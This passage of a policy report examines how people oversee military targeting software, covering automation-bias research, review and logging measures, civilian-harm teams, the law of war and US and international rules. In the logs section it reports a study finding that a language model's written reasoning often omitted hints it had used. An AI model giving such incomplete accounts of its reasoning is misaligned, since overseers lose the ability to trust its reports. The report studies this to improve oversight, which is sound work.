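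Officers' authority to refuse a nomination is harder to study, but a headquarters could measure how often they use it. If an independent spot check finds that 100 of every 1,000 nominations are wrong and officers refuse only five of every 1,000, they are catching at most 5 per cent of the errors. Armed forces rarely publish either rate. In 2022, the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms in civilian government, and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect.

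Designers and trainers have proposed several measures to make review work better.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Show the age and source of information | Old or repeated reports look current or confirmed | Clutter, and warnings that people learn to dismiss |
| Show uncertainty | Doubtful identifications look certain | Repeated testing in each new region |
| Take a second look using a separate source | Everyone relies on the same faulty record | Drone flights, analysts and delay |
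| Record a judgement before seeing the advice | The advice becomes the starting point | Time, and good advice that people reject |
| Plant test errors | People stop checking because errors are rare | Staff time, and a risk that a fake escapes |
| Practise without the system | Skills fade, and staff are helpless when the network fails | Training days |
| Keep logs | Nobody can trace a mistake or learn from it | Reviewers' time, and a record worth stealing |

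### Age, source and uncertainty

Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old records before the Minab strike, so displaying a record's age isn't enough. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) found a similar problem in medicine. Doctors overrode 53 per cent of some 157,000 software warnings about risky prescriptions, and reviewers judged only about half of the overrides they examined to be appropriate.

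People might take age warnings more seriously if there were fewer of them. If a share $r$ of sites changes use each year, the share of wrong records reaches a limit $\epsilon$ after

$$t = \frac{\ln(1-\epsilon)}{\ln(1-r)}$$

years. With a limit of 5 per cent, the warning should appear after about five years for sites that change at 1 per cent a year, two and a half years at 2 per cent, and one year at 5 per cent. Barracks would then trigger a warning well before runways. Somebody would first have to measure how fast each kind of site changes, and no such figures seem to be public.

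Some evidence from a military task supports showing users how uncertain an aid is. In 2009, Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands had 24 people decide whether to shoot at simulated soldiers. An aid identified friendly soldiers and marked everyone else "unknown", though some of the unknowns were friendly too. Participants who were told how reliable the "unknown" label was relied on it more appropriately. The evidence for showing an aid's confidence as it changes from moment to moment comes from civil aviation. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) tested 30 instructor pilots in a simulator with an aid for dealing with ice. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence stalled less often and more often reversed a response that proved wrong.

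The reliability information given to people in both studies was roughly accurate. But in a region with few launchers, a detector's score of 0.90 can mean an 8 per cent chance of a launcher, and displaying that score more prominently would make matters worse. Reliability is even harder to establish for forecasts about people. CSET warns that no software can remove the uncertainty from questions such as what the enemy will do. Engineers can check a tank detector's scores against thousands of images, but they don't have thousands of comparable river crossings to check a forecast that gives a 70 per cent chance of an attack at dawn.

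### When explanations mislead

Civilian experiments suggest caution about having software explain its answers, the natural remedy when a score tells an officer too little. In several experiments, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York flats with help from a model. People who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

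Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians on cases of breathing failure, and for some cases they used a model they had deliberately biased. The model's explanations highlighted the parts of an X-ray it had used, which could be irrelevant to the diagnosis when the model was biased.

| What clinicians saw | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73% |
| Sound model | 76% |
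| Sound model with explanation | 77% |
| Biased model | 62% |
| Biased model with explanation | 64% |

The explanation should have exposed the bias, but the gain of two points was too small to distinguish from chance.

Experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) may explain why these results differ from more hopeful ones. In the experiments, 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help, and explanations reduced misplaced trust when checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. A box drawn round the "launch tube" would meet that condition, since an officer can see at a glance that it's the arm of a crane. Three paragraphs on why a battalion will cross at dawn would not, because checking them takes about as long as thinking the problem through.

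### Deciding first and looking again

An officer who commits to an answer before seeing the software's recommendation can't use that recommendation as a starting point. Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024) found that in simulated court cases, wrong advice reduced people's accuracy more when it came before their own judgement than after it.

The drawback is that people can become attached to their first answer. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists and found that those who recorded a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often, whether the AI was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it.

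The officer who is right about 80 per cent of aircraft illustrates this trade-off. Suppose he always follows the system when he has not first recorded his own answer, but switches to the system's answer in only half of the cases where they disagree when he has recorded one.

| Conditions | System's accuracy | Always follows the system | Records first, switches half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 90% | 85% |
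| Haze | 60% | 60% | 70% |

Recording first loses five points in clear weather and gains ten in haze, so on these figures it helps overall only if haze is present more than a third of the time. That makes it a poor rule for every routine alert, but it makes more sense for strikes, where a wrong approval does far more harm than a wrong refusal, and in places where nobody has tested the software.

People may also resist safeguards that make them think before accepting an AI's advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested three such safeguards with 199 people who received AI advice about meals. One safeguard had people record a choice first. Together, the three reduced over-reliance compared with giving explanations, but participants liked the most effective designs least. Headquarters staff under time pressure would probably switch such a feature off if they could.

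A second person can catch errors that the first misses. Paul Taylor and Henry Potts (2008) combined studies of breast screening and found that a second human reader raised the odds of detecting a cancer by 8 to 10 per cent. The computer aids of the time had no clear effect. Both readers examine the same scan, so these studies measure the value of a second person rather than that of a separate source of information. The case for separate sources rests on calculations about shared errors and on incidents such as the false warships, which radar satellites exposed. No experiment seems to have measured how many bad nominations a separate source catches in a working headquarters.

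### Planted errors and practice

People checking for something miss it more often when it is rarely there. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Airports deal with this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and telling the screener straight afterwards that the weapon was not real.

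A headquarters could do the same with nominations. If 10 in 1,000 are wrong, adding 40 fakes raises the share of bad ones from 1 per cent to nearly 5. The fakes also let the headquarters estimate what share of errors its officers catch, which is otherwise very hard to learn. If officers catch 24 of the 40, they are probably catching between 45 and 75 per cent of errors of that kind. The fakes have to resemble real mistakes, though, and the software must make it impossible to send one to a weapon, because exercise data can be mistaken for real data, as it was in NORAD's false attack warning of 1979.

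Letting trainees see a decision aid give bad advice may also help. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail in training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The study was small, took place in a laboratory and had no connection to targeting.

Practice without any aid protects a different set of skills. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots could still fly by hand quite well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If staff officers are similar, they would do better to practise working out from raw reports where the enemy is and what it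 intends than to spend a day plotting symbols on paper.

CSET recommends formalizing such preparation through examinations for operators involved in lethal operations, regular certification of units, and criteria that commanders set in advance for when and where a unit may use the software. For instance, a commander could rule that a detector trained on desert images may not be used to nominate targets in snow. These proposals are sensible and borrow from how armed forces manage other dangerous equipment, but no published trial has tested them with decision-support software.

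### Logs and reviews

Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 sets of results covering 2,136 people and found that structured debriefings improved performance by about 25 per cent on average, which supports reviewing decisions. Logs make these reviews more accurate because memory is unreliable after a crisis. Crew members aboard the USS Vincennes reported a descending aircraft, and investigators knew it had been climbing only because the ship's computers had recorded it.

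A useful log would include which version of the model was running, how much time the officer took, and what the officer saw, including filters and warnings. Bo (2026), in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, suggests blockchain-based audit trails, which make later tampering easy to detect but don't show whether an entry was true when it was recorded.

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to keep the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. But the written reasoning may omit what produced the answer. When Anthropic (2025) put hints in test questions, its Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used one. Newer models may do better, but investigators should also have the documents the model received, so that they can run the question again.

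### Teams that look for civilians

For a few years the US military employed people whose work included carrying out several of these measures. On 29 August 2021, an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children, after analysts mistook an aid worker for a militant. A year later the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, approved a plan to reduce civilian harm. It set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and put specialists in the major commands to map where people lived and what they depended on, such as hospitals and water plants. The plan also called for teams to challenge a target's identification before a strike. In December 2023 the Pentagon turned the plan into a standing instruction.

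Such a team can give a headquarters separate information and a second look, and its members can object without fearing that it will count against their output. It also requires staff and slows some strikes. Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, has long complained that restrictive rules stop troops from fighting effectively. Under him, the Pentagon moved in early 2025 to close the programme, although Congress had written the centre into law. By the time of the Minab strike, the Pentagon had made the deep cuts that officials later described to the Los Angeles Times.

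Nobody has shown how many lives the teams saved. Wars differ too much for a simple before-and-after count to measure this, and the programme had barely finished hiring when the cuts began. The better argument for the teams is that they were among the few people in a headquarters whose main task was to find what the target list had left out.

### The duty to verify

The law of war applies to a strike whether a person or a program proposed the target. The main text is Article 57 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires those who plan an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. The protocol also says that attackers who doubt whether a school is in military use must presume that it isn't. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

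"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. Better software may therefore raise the standard. Comparing every target with public maps was impractical when an analyst had to do it by hand, but it is hard to call the check infeasible when a computer can do it in seconds. Bo writes that platforms of this kind can flag old data and prompt staff to obtain newer images, and that failing to set them up to do so would itself breach the duty to take precautions.

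That seems right where commanders knew of the function and had time to use it. It is less clear where a contractor chose the settings and no one told the staff. Bo also argues that a gross failure to verify, though not itself a war crime, can be evidence of the intent or recklessness that a war crime requires. A prosecutor would need to know what the commander saw, which is another reason to keep logs.

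### Pentagon policy

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks plans. Senior officials may need to approve a drone that picks its own target before the military can develop or field it. If Maven recommends the same target and an officer approves it with a click, the directive doesn't cover the recommendation.

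Officials agree the directive is out of date, though for different reasons. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst said the military was linking AI-driven targeting to autonomous munitions at a pace the directive wasn't designed for, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating", citing enemy capabilities and lessons from Iran. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions and says no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

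Most recent policy has pushed for speed. In his AI strategy memorandum of January 2026, Hegseth told the department to field the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He also set up a board to remove bureaucratic barriers, and judged that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). No revised text appears to be public.

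Replacing models quickly makes training difficult, because officers have to learn each new model's weaknesses and a unit's certification may apply to software it no longer uses.

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is broader than the directive because it applies to decision-support systems as well as weapons. The United States launched it, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. It recommends that states test systems throughout their life and train users in ways that reduce automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors.

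### New legislation

Congress has begun to add requirements through the annual defence act. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the act for fiscal year 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules for 2027 that would require human supervision, ways to intervene, and records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The rules would also create a repository of failures and near misses and ban using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to make sure that the systems work against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

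It's uncertain how far these rules would apply to software such as Maven. A related Senate bill, S. 4682, would give operators enough information about a system's "decision logic" to oversee it, but the clause is about weapon systems. Another, S. 4656, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That definition excludes software that produces a list of targets an officer must approve.

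The House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, with a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). It also requires updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons (Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*). Negotiators had not released a final text by early December, when Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that it could come within days. Until it is released, the public cannot know which of these provisions survived.

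### The talks in Geneva

International negotiations have focused on autonomous weapons. The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Governments gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, and noted that 163 states had backed such negotiations in a UN committee the month before.

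About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). A treaty might not affect decision-support systems, because the weapons under discussion select and attack targets without human intervention (Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026), whereas a person approves what Maven or Lavender proposes. Some of the ideas could still apply to decision support, since Kahn notes that the experts' draft text mentions automation bias.

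### Specific rules or existing duties

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue for rules specific to decision support. They say the software narrows the choices before a human sees them, so a rule about final approval comes too late. They would extend Directive 3000.09 to cover the software, name one accountable person for each engagement, require careful review of every AI-generated target at each stage, and have lawyers review the software as they would a new weapon. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* also calls for guardrails in the 2027 defence act.

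The review requirement would take a lot of staff time. If each target needed six ten-minute reviews, 1,000 targets would take 1,000 hours, or a full day's work for 125 officers. Supporters could reply that a force unable to spare 125 officers shouldn't be striking 1,000 targets in a day. But if commanders kept the same number of targets and shortened the reviews, officers would sign off on each target six times with very little checking.

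Kahn doubts that requiring a human at each step is the right remedy. She argues that putting a person in front of a machine gives false security and can add to the workload of people already under stress. She would rely on testing, doctrine and rigorous training, with commanders responsible for accidents as they are when a ship runs aground. Armed forces control how their members use equipment far more closely than most employers do, so they could be unusually good at this. Existing law covers the strike, and a special rule would have to define decision support, which could mean anything from Maven to a spreadsheet.

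Much of this disagreement is about whether armed forces will carry out checks that nobody requires. Minab counts against relying on discretion, because the law of war applied in full there but the extra checks were optional. Kahn's approach also needs a funded test office and a training programme that can keep up with new models. Current policy is weakening the test office and straining the training programme.

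Her objection to counting approvals is still a good one, and the problem of definition remains. A rule could avoid both by restricting strikes according to the type of target instead of the software used. For example, it could forbid a planned strike on a fixed site until someone has compared the site's record with recent evidence from a separate source and logged the findings, with a narrow exception for troops under attack. The rule would apply equally to a target list from Maven and one typed by an analyst, and it would have covered the strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.
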